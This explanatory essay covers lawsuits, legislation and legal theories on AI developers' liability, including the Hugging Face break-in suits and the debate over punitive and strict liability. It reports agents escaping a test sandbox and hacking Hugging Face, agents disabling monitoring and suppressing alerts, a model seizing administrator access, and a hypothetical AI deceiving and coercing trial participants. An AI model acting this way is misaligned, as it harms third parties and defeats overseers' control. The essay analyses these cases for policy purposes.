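In October, eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so the order might in effect ban OpenAI from developing these models.

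### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a hack that the company admits its agents carried out. In July the agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and to take away any profits from the practices he objects to. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

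A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. States like the theory because a court can order a defendant to remove the danger as well as pay for past harm. Courts disagree about how far it extends. California's courts made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from old houses, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the theory to opioid sales. A judge may also question whether any danger remains if OpenAI has already fixed the weaknesses that the agents exploited.

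OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since the break-in OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for detecting when agents depart from instructions. His objection to OpenAI being singled out is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules but a weak legal defence, because American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that an entire industry can be careless.

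Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company had reported in October that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such reports help everyone trying to make these systems safer, but a company that sees them quoted in a complaint has a reason to publish fewer. Shavell's warning that liability can discourage research into a danger applies here, although a company that hid such findings could be in a worse legal position if discovery later exposed them.

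### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court for a much broader order in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

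Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in. The nonprofits allege that agents also tried to hack a university's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They then cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They argue that companies which admit they may cause a catastrophe, and cannot reliably control their systems, have no right to keep making those systems more powerful.

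California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks
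- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The case against the fourth practice has the clearest basis in existing law, because hacking is already a crime when a person does it. Someone would still have to show that a company is responsible for what its agent did unasked. No statute prohibits developing a very capable model, so the nonprofits have to rely on broader ideas such as public nuisance to challenge it.

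EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits suing Meta and other AI companies want two court orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of 12 November 2026. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on the market. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

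Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found that lawyers were already doubtful in September that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. One obstacle is standing. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, a requirement that does not apply to California's attorney general. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The resources must have gone to something other than the lawsuit, and each defendant will probably argue that the nonprofits would have campaigned about AI anyway. Federal courts, such as the one that dismissed the challenges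 to the asbestos ban, apply stricter rules that do not bind a California judge.

The nonprofits must also connect the harm to the order they seek. The incidents they list involved unauthorised access and a false report, which a judge could address by requiring better isolation during tests or banning unsupervised internet access. A ban on all further progress would rest mainly on predictions. Amodei's 25% estimate concerns the future of AI in general, not one company's next model. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety failures substantial but objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. People also use medicines and aircraft without being able to predict every failure.

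Enforcing the ban would be difficult too. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means when a model can improve at mathematics and get worse at something else. The order would bind only five developers, so their competitors, including those in China, could continue development. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require settling complicated economic policy, and this one clearly could. Among the older cases, Napster's shutdown is the nearest precedent for stopping a service outright, but that judge was enforcing a copyright statute against known infringing files.

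Developers have also been sued for agreeing to slow down together. After several publicly agreed to "pace the frontier," AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the agreement illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid coordinating on safety. A slowdown that a court or legislature imposed would carry much less antitrust risk than one the companies arranged themselves.

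### What developers changed, and why

Developers have changed their products repeatedly since the first injury suits. The table lists the main changes and what came shortly before each one.

| Change | When | What came before it | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI shows a suicide helpline when users mention self-harm | October 2024 | Garcia's suit | The suit and its publicity |
| Character.AI gives teenagers a separate model and parents a report on use | December 2024 to March 2025 | A further suit by Texas families | The suits |
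| ChatGPT gets parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines' suit | The suit and its publicity |
| ChatGPT estimates users' ages | Announced September 2025, introduced January 2026 | The Raines' suit, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing | Several causes together |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Suits, the federal inquiry, a California law, a Senate bill | Regulators and new laws |
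| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | By September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, Florida's suit | The break-in |
| OpenAI and Anthropic promise outside safety checks | September 2026 | Reports of many more incidents | Government pressure and publicity |

The best evidence that a suit changed a product comes from ChatGPT's parental controls. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would introduce them, and it did so about five weeks later. It may have begun the work earlier, since few companies design such a feature in five weeks, but the suit seems to have brought the launch forward. It is harder to say how much of the pressure was legal. Newspapers around the world reported the Raines' allegations within hours, and a company might have responded to that coverage even if it expected to win in court.

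Publicity can lead a developer to act without an injury suit, as it did at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation, and within about two weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussion of self-harm with teenagers. OpenAI and Character Technologies might also have acted after a newspaper investigation alone. But the families' suits supplied the chat logs that made the stories about those two companies so damaging, which means the suits partly caused the publicity.

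Regulators and legislators probably did more than Garcia's suit to end open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI. The company kept the feature for a year after she sued, then dropped it soon after the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into chatbots and children, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. The California law requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Garcia had campaigned for the law, so her suit may have contributed indirectly.

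OpenAI's training pause is less connected to litigation than some reports suggest. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause before Florida asked for an injunction. Claims Journal mentions the pause as something the company said after that request, which could give the impression that the request caused it. Florida's original suit was already pending when OpenAI announced the pause, but it was mostly about children and deceptive marketing. OpenAI said it would resume training only after "alignment improvements", which is a response to agents that escape their restrictions. The company would have had good reason to pause after the break-in even if nobody had sued.

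The promise of outside safety checks came in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline and no penalty for companies that ignore it. A court could enforce an injunction, but no judge has yet granted one to the states and nonprofits seeking it.

The changes may also have done less for safety than their timing suggests. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", and the state's first words are "Not so", Orlando Weekly reports. That is a plaintiff's view, but the controls do work only if a parent knows about them and links an account to the child's. The children most at risk may be those who confide in a chatbot without their parents' knowledge. Age estimates do not need a parent's help, but they can mistake a teenager for an adult. A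 fair test would compare how often the systems respond dangerously to young users before and after each change, but the companies hold most of the data needed.

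## How could AI developers limit what lawsuits cost them?

An AI developer can settle lawsuits privately, use contracts to restrict what customers may claim, keep the risk in a separate company, or ask legislators for protection. Developers already do the first two. No major developer is known to have moved AI injury claims into a separate company or a bankruptcy. Congress has not passed a law broadly protecting AI developers from liability, or one making them easier to sue.

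### Settling early and in private

Character Technologies and Google settled with Megan Garcia and several other families before any jury heard the evidence. A settlement like this can keep both the amount a company pays and its documents private. During discovery, judges often forbid the two sides to share confidential material with outsiders. Most of that material becomes public only if a lawyer files it in court or shows it to a jury, and an early settlement can prevent both.

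Settling also gives a company some control over precedent. It can pay the plaintiffs with the strongest evidence and fight those with the weakest, so that appeals courts mostly hear cases the company expects to win. A plaintiff with only one case has little reason to refuse a good offer in order to seek a precedent that would help others.

Suppose a family could expect $5 million from a trial, and documents shown at the trial would raise the value of 500 other claims by $100,000 each. Settling with the family would save the company $50 million on those claims, so it could offer the family several times the $5 million and still save money. The other 500 claimants would get less money and might never find out why.

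*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues against relying on lawsuits partly because litigation often "buries useful information under confidentiality agreements". That is a fair criticism of private settlements, but Minnesota made the cigarette companies publish their documents as a condition of settling, and the states now suing OpenAI could demand the same.

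A class action cannot be settled in secret, because a judge must approve the terms and class members must receive notice of them. The public therefore knows what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Florida, where Garcia sued, also has a law that voids agreements to conceal a public hazard, although it does not require companies to reveal what they paid. Even when a settlement is confidential, other lawyers learn from it that the company is willing to pay, which is one reason the cigarette companies refused for forty years to settle.

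### Terms of service

Most software comes with terms that disclaim liability, which customers accept with a click. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that makers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until courts stopped enforcing them. Software makers kept theirs, partly because software rarely caused physical injuries and partly because lawyers struggled to define what a careful programmer would have done. Ball thinks AI may end this protection.

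OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers, for example, limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. Customers also gave up class actions and agreed to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator, unless they opted out within 30 days.

An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, and the loser can rarely appeal. The ban on class actions matters most when many people each lose a little. Lawyers can partly get around the ban by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, and the fees alone came to about $9.5 million.

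Terms of service that require arbitration or cap liability are weakest in the cases developers have most reason to fear. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate hearing that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15, which also capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied claiming that the cap applied to her case. Minors can generally cancel contracts, and states differ on whether a dead person's agreement to arbitrate binds the family. California voids terms that excuse a company from liability for fraud or deliberate injury.

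Contracts with business customers often move costs towards the developer. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to cover certain customers' losses if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. Such a promise, called an indemnity, reassures customers and usually lets the developer run the defence. It also favours large developers, because a start-up's indemnity is worth little if paying it would bankrupt the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to demand extra contractual protection.

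### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus for its stock market listing that its contracts may not protect it from claims over its AI agents. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described the draft in September. Customers give these agents deep access to their systems and may leave them running for days. An agent could delete data or make payments that nobody can reverse. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company said its limits on liability might not be "enforceable or adequate" for such losses. It also said the law has not yet settled when an agent's actions bind the person or business that deployed it.

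Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it in November. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the public version lists possible claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of consumer protection law. It also states that whether an AI system is a product or a service is still an open question, and that the answer could affect how much the company owes.

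AI developers can limit shareholder lawsuits by disclosing their risks. Shareholders who lose money often sue claiming that a company hid a danger, and their case is weaker if the company described that danger before they bought. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages. But injured people can quote such disclosures to show that the company foresaw the harm, and California has already used OpenAI's safety reports this way.

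Contracts don't help a developer when the person harmed never agreed to one. In one incident described in the filing, an early version of a model being tested found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Hugging Face and the victims of the Florida State University shooting also didn't need to accept any terms of service to be harmed. Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk of each use, and that developers get a shield from injury suits in return. A reader of his newsletter objected that a bystander is not party to the contract and that the developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply. Ball's plan does allow contracts to include money for bystanders, but they would have no say in how much.

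### Could a separate company hold the risk?

A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a developer could put a risky product, such as a companion chatbot, into a subsidiary with few assets. If claims exceeded those assets, the subsidiary would fail but the parent would survive.

Putting a product in a separate subsidiary would work better for an app than for the model behind it. Courts can ignore the separation if the subsidiary is a sham, and a parent is always liable for its own conduct. If the parent trained the model, plaintiffs could sue it directly for building a defective component. Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, and Google joined the settlement.

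A developer could also try the Texas two-step after claims arrive, but the main benefit now would be delay. Since *Purdue*, it could not count on protecting the healthy company from claimants who object, and a court might dismiss the case for lack of financial distress, as happened to Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary.

Putting a whole AI developer into bankruptcy would be more dangerous for the company than bankruptcy was for Johns-Manville. Manville's insulation factories could keep running for six years under a court's supervision, but an AI developer's researchers could leave for a competitor within weeks. Injured people might also recover little, because they would share the company's assets with suppliers, who can claim damages if the bankrupt company cancels their contracts. If suppliers had valid claims of $90 billion, injured people had valid claims of $10 billion, and $20 billion was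 available for both groups, the injured people would get $2 billion.

The unusual ownership of some AI developers does not obviously protect them from the cost of lawsuits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a founders' company with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters and a trust that can elect most of the board. Neither has a right to profits, and injured people would still sue Anthropic itself. The company must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns part of the business but does not take on its liabilities.

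Going public would give plaintiffs more to collect. In the November amendment, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. With that money, the company would be less likely to be bankrupted by many ordinary injury claims, so it would find a bankruptcy filing harder to justify.

### Proposals in Congress and the states

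The table shows where the main American measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Effect on developers' liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Would have blocked many state AI rules | House passed it in May 2025; Senate removed it, 99–1, that July |
| Great American AI Act | Would suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Draft published in June 2026; not law |
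| RISE Act | Would shield developers that disclose how their models work, when professionals use them | Introduced in June 2025; not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Would create a federal right to sue over defective AI | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| California SB 813 | Would have shielded developers that met outside safety standards | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Would have made developers liable for some harm even if they were careful | Did not pass in 2025 |
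| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires safety plans; only the state can enforce it | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. EPIC, a privacy group, has since contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

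The most developed attempt in Congress is a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would combine a three-year freeze on state laws with audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

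Such a freeze would protect developers far more if it also stopped injury suits. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". A suit over what a chatbot told a child could fall outside that wording, or a developer could argue that the suit was really about how it trained the model. The Supreme Court has read similar statutes both ways. In 2002 it held that a ban on a state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not bar injury suits, but in 2008 it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did bar many of them. If Congress leaves the wording vague, courts could spend years deciding whether the law shields developers from liability.

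The RISE Act, proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, is narrower. A developer would be immune from liability for errors its product made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documentation, including known failures, and keep it up to date. Reckless developers would get no protection. The professional would still owe the client ordinary care, so a patient could sue a doctor who relied on a bad answer but perhaps not the company that supplied it. The Act would not help OpenAI against the Raines, because no professional was involved.

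Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act to make it easier to sue AI companies. It would treat AI systems as products, let injured people and governments sue in federal court, and restrict contract terms that waive users' rights. The R Street Institute objects that developers could not tell in advance what the bill's open-ended standards required and would become too cautious. Courts already apply similar standards to the design of cars and drugs, but in those areas they have decades of cases to draw on.

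Two failed bills show how far apart state proposals are. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that under Rhode Island's bill, liability would have depended on whether an AI system's act would be negligent or intentional if a person had done it. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer, the stranger could have sued the developer without proving that the developer was careless. California's bill would have given a developer a defence if it met standards set by an outside body, even if no statute required those standards.

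Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse, so the sponsors of the RISE and AI LEAD Acts would have to reintroduce them. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass a liability shield with no regulation attached, and Trump would probably veto a broad new right to sue. A bill that combines some protection from lawsuits with some regulation has a better chance, though House Democrats have already rejected one version.

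### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

The directive also eases a problem for families, who know far less about ChatGPT than OpenAI does. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

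Several protections that developers use in America will not work against these claims. Contracts cannot exclude or cap liability for them. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative in Europe. Developers remain responsible for defects that their later updates introduce. In most member states, they can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could cover many defects in models whose behaviour surprises even their makers.

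The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy, and companies cannot claim under it. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims of some of these harms by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's or user's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm must therefore rely on other laws, including national rules on fault, which differ across the EU's 27 countries.

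### The case for and against a federal shield

AI Frontiers argues that fifty sets of state rules would be especially hard on small developers. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so every new state law adds legal work, which large companies already have staff to do. R Street Institute adds that one company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may build the app, and none can predict how a court will divide liability among them. The institute expects developers to respond with overly cautious designs and to abandon some products.

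The point about small companies is the most persuasive, since ROSS closed under the cost of a lawsuit before any judge had ruled against it. The point about fifty different sets of state laws is stronger for new AI statutes than for ordinary injury suits, because injury law has always varied by state and carmakers still sell the same models nationwide. R Street also claims that lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on injury suits, but RAND's figure was 58 cents even for asbestos litigation, which was notoriously wasteful. Research on innovation suggests that very high liability discourages new products while moderate liability does not, which supports limiting extreme awards rather than ending lawsuits.

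Few of these writers want developers to have complete immunity. R Street accepts liability when a defective system causes a tangible injury, and AI Frontiers calls Garcia's suit "unquestionably warranted". The danger is a federal law that removes both state rules and lawsuits without replacing them, as Congress largely did for gun makers. Injured people would then bear the losses themselves. Developers would have only reputation and conscience to keep them careful, and reputation does little to prevent harms that customers cannot see.

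Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that developers could accept a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in exchange for firm limits on liability. Alternatively, an industry body could set safety standards, and companies that met them would be protected from lawsuits. He admits that politics can distort a regulator's work and that courts tend to weaken such protections over time. It also matters to the public which comes first, because developers that already have protection from lawsuits have less reason to accept the regulation that was supposed to come with it.

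The Obernolte–Trahan draft has an expiry date, which would give Congress a chance to reconsider. But the nuclear industry's cap on liability also began as a ten-year measure, and it now runs until 2065.

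## Can liability deter harms too large for a developer to pay for?

Even if Congress never caps what AI developers owe, a company cannot pay more than it is worth. This limit, known as the judgment-proof problem, hardly affects the largest developers in ordinary lawsuits, but it would matter a great deal in the catastrophes that some of their executives warn about.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules, so $10 trillion equals about a million deaths. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is only $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm.

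Suppose the developer could halve the risk by delaying the release for six months, at a cost of $2 billion. The delay would prevent $5 billion in expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $0.25 billion, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to wait.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that developers pay for the risk of harms too large to compensate when they cause smaller accidents that could have been far worse. A court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's own loss, to cover the risk the developer imposed on everyone else.

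Weil gives an example in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A company asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The company can afford to pay for this harm. But it had released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal, and it could not have been sure the system would do so only in a drug trial.

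In the earlier example, the developer's expected liability is $9.5 billion less than the expected harm. If the same model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident of this kind, a court would have to charge $190 billion per accident to make up the difference (5% of $190 billion is $9.5 billion), which is 1,900 times the harm the accident did. If the six-month delay also halved the chance of the smaller accident, it would now save the developer about $5 billion, and the developer would wait.

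The developer can pay $190 billion, but the plan would fail if near misses were much rarer. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. With these numbers, the plan works only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. A $50 million filter that stopped deception in drug trials and did nothing else would save this developer $9.5 billion. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would base punitive damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. That removes the reward for the filter, but developers would then pay little for the risk of a catastrophe with no closely related near miss. He accepts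 that other policies would have to deal with such risks.

Juries would have to estimate all these probabilities from conflicting expert testimony. Weil thinks mistakes are tolerable as long as juries do not lean consistently in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. However, the developer's limited wealth would lower that average, since underestimates would reduce its payments in full but it could not pay all the damages from large overestimates. If one jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the damages would be $19 billion. If another put it at 1 in 100, they would be $1.9 trillion, of which the developer could pay about a quarter.

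Competition could weaken the deterrent too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing for a prize that only the winner gets. If one waits, its rival deploys and exposes both to the same catastrophe, so waiting protects nobody. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect either developer's decision. Smaller disasters do not slow the race either, because the developers can still win the prize.

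Liability can slow the race in Tan's model because only the developer that deploys has to pay. But the liability must equal twice the loss that the catastrophe would cause each developer, and Tan argues that the threat would deter even if nobody could enforce it afterwards. That is hard to accept, since a developer has little to fear if it knows nobody could collect. Weil's damages avoid this difficulty because they apply to accidents after which courts still work. The real race is also less extreme than the one in the model, because several developers sell similar products and the second-best developer still earns billions.

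### The limit on punitive damages

American courts could not award 1,900 times the harm under current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. It wrote that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy constitutional due process. Nine times $100 million is $900 million, less than half a percent of what Weil's plan requires in the example. With a 5% chance of the accident, an award of that size would raise the developer's expected liability by only $45 million.

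The Court has sometimes considered harm that almost happened when reviewing punitive damages. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007, in a smoker's case against Philip Morris, it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the $10 trillion in harm in the example would fall on such people.

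Weil answers that the due process limit is largely about fair warning, so a statute that specified in advance how courts would calculate the damages might satisfy it. A copyright case offers some support. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld $222,000 in statutory damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs. It held that the Supreme Court's ratio test did not apply, partly because the statute had given notice of the range. It is much less certain that the Supreme Court would accept the same reasoning for a $190 billion award.

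A statute would also be necessary because courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer might create a serious risk without either. Weil told AXRP that he does not expect judges to drop this requirement. They have not adopted even Polinsky and Shavell's simpler proposal to raise damages when wrongdoers often avoid being sued. State legislatures could remove the requirement but could not override the constitutional limit.

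### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil would also hold developers strictly liable. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities whose risks remain large even when people are careful. A plaintiff claiming negligence usually has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and there may be none if nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Under strict liability, the developer must also consider whether to release the model at all.

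The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill in July that would impose strict liability on frontier developers while still allowing negligence claims. It would bar forced arbitration and liability waivers, and would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury. These terms would help victims recover damages from a solvent company, but would not increase the money available to pay them after a catastrophe.

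In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, a negligence standard for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. He objects that strict liability charges a developer for all the harm its model does, while much of the benefit goes to other people. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused accurate information about medicine doses, it would make its chatbot refuse many people who need the answer. Weil replies that governments can subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to refuse that question.

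One could limit strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities are dangerous enough. A model that conducts a cyberattack on its own is dangerous, but one that finds flaws in computer code may help defenders more than attackers. He also notes that courts usually apply this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A legislature could extend it to sellers, but would still have to decide which abilities qualify.

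His argument about catastrophes relies on negligence deterring better than strict liability when a company cannot pay in full. Under strict liability, a company worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything whether its model did $1 trillion or $5 trillion in damage, so it would choose the riskier release if that were more profitable. Under negligence, it might owe nothing if it made the safer choice.

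Another example from Ramakrishnan shows how far this incentive goes. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the chance of a $200 billion harm. The last two columns below show what each programme would cost the developer, including its expected liability.

| Programme | Price | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Developer's total cost if a court accepts the programme as reasonable care |
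|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one for an extra $150 million. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer adopts it, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to spend on the basic programme and the resulting liability. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer chooses the basic one and accepts the risk of being sued. Negligence improves on strict liability here only if courts set the standard below the comprehensive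 programme.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. Courts ask whether a driver was careful but rarely whether her trip was worth the risk, and Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have allowed negligence claims against drug companies for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no case of a developer arguing in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. That argument might instead persuade a jury that the company should not have released the model.

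He would make negligence easier to prove in the clearest cases. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person, such as encouraging a child's suicide, the jury could infer without expert evidence that the developer had been careless. Courts already draw similar inferences when an ordinary product plainly malfunctions. He would also extend developers' duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law usually excludes, such as losses to a fraudulent AI sales agent.

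With these changes, many victims of ordinary accidents would have nearly as good a case under negligence as under strict liability. The choice between the two rules matters more for large risks. Strict liability works better when the developer can pay for the harm and only the developer knows which precautions would work. Negligence works better when the developer cannot pay but a court can recognise reasonable care. Neither rule gives an adequate incentive when the developer cannot pay for the harm and the court does not know the best precaution.

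Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot be the main safeguard. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He now argues that dangerous abilities are emerging and that independent experts or officials must be able to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejected the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argued partly that regulators may not know which precautions to require, whereas liability leaves that decision to developers, who know more.

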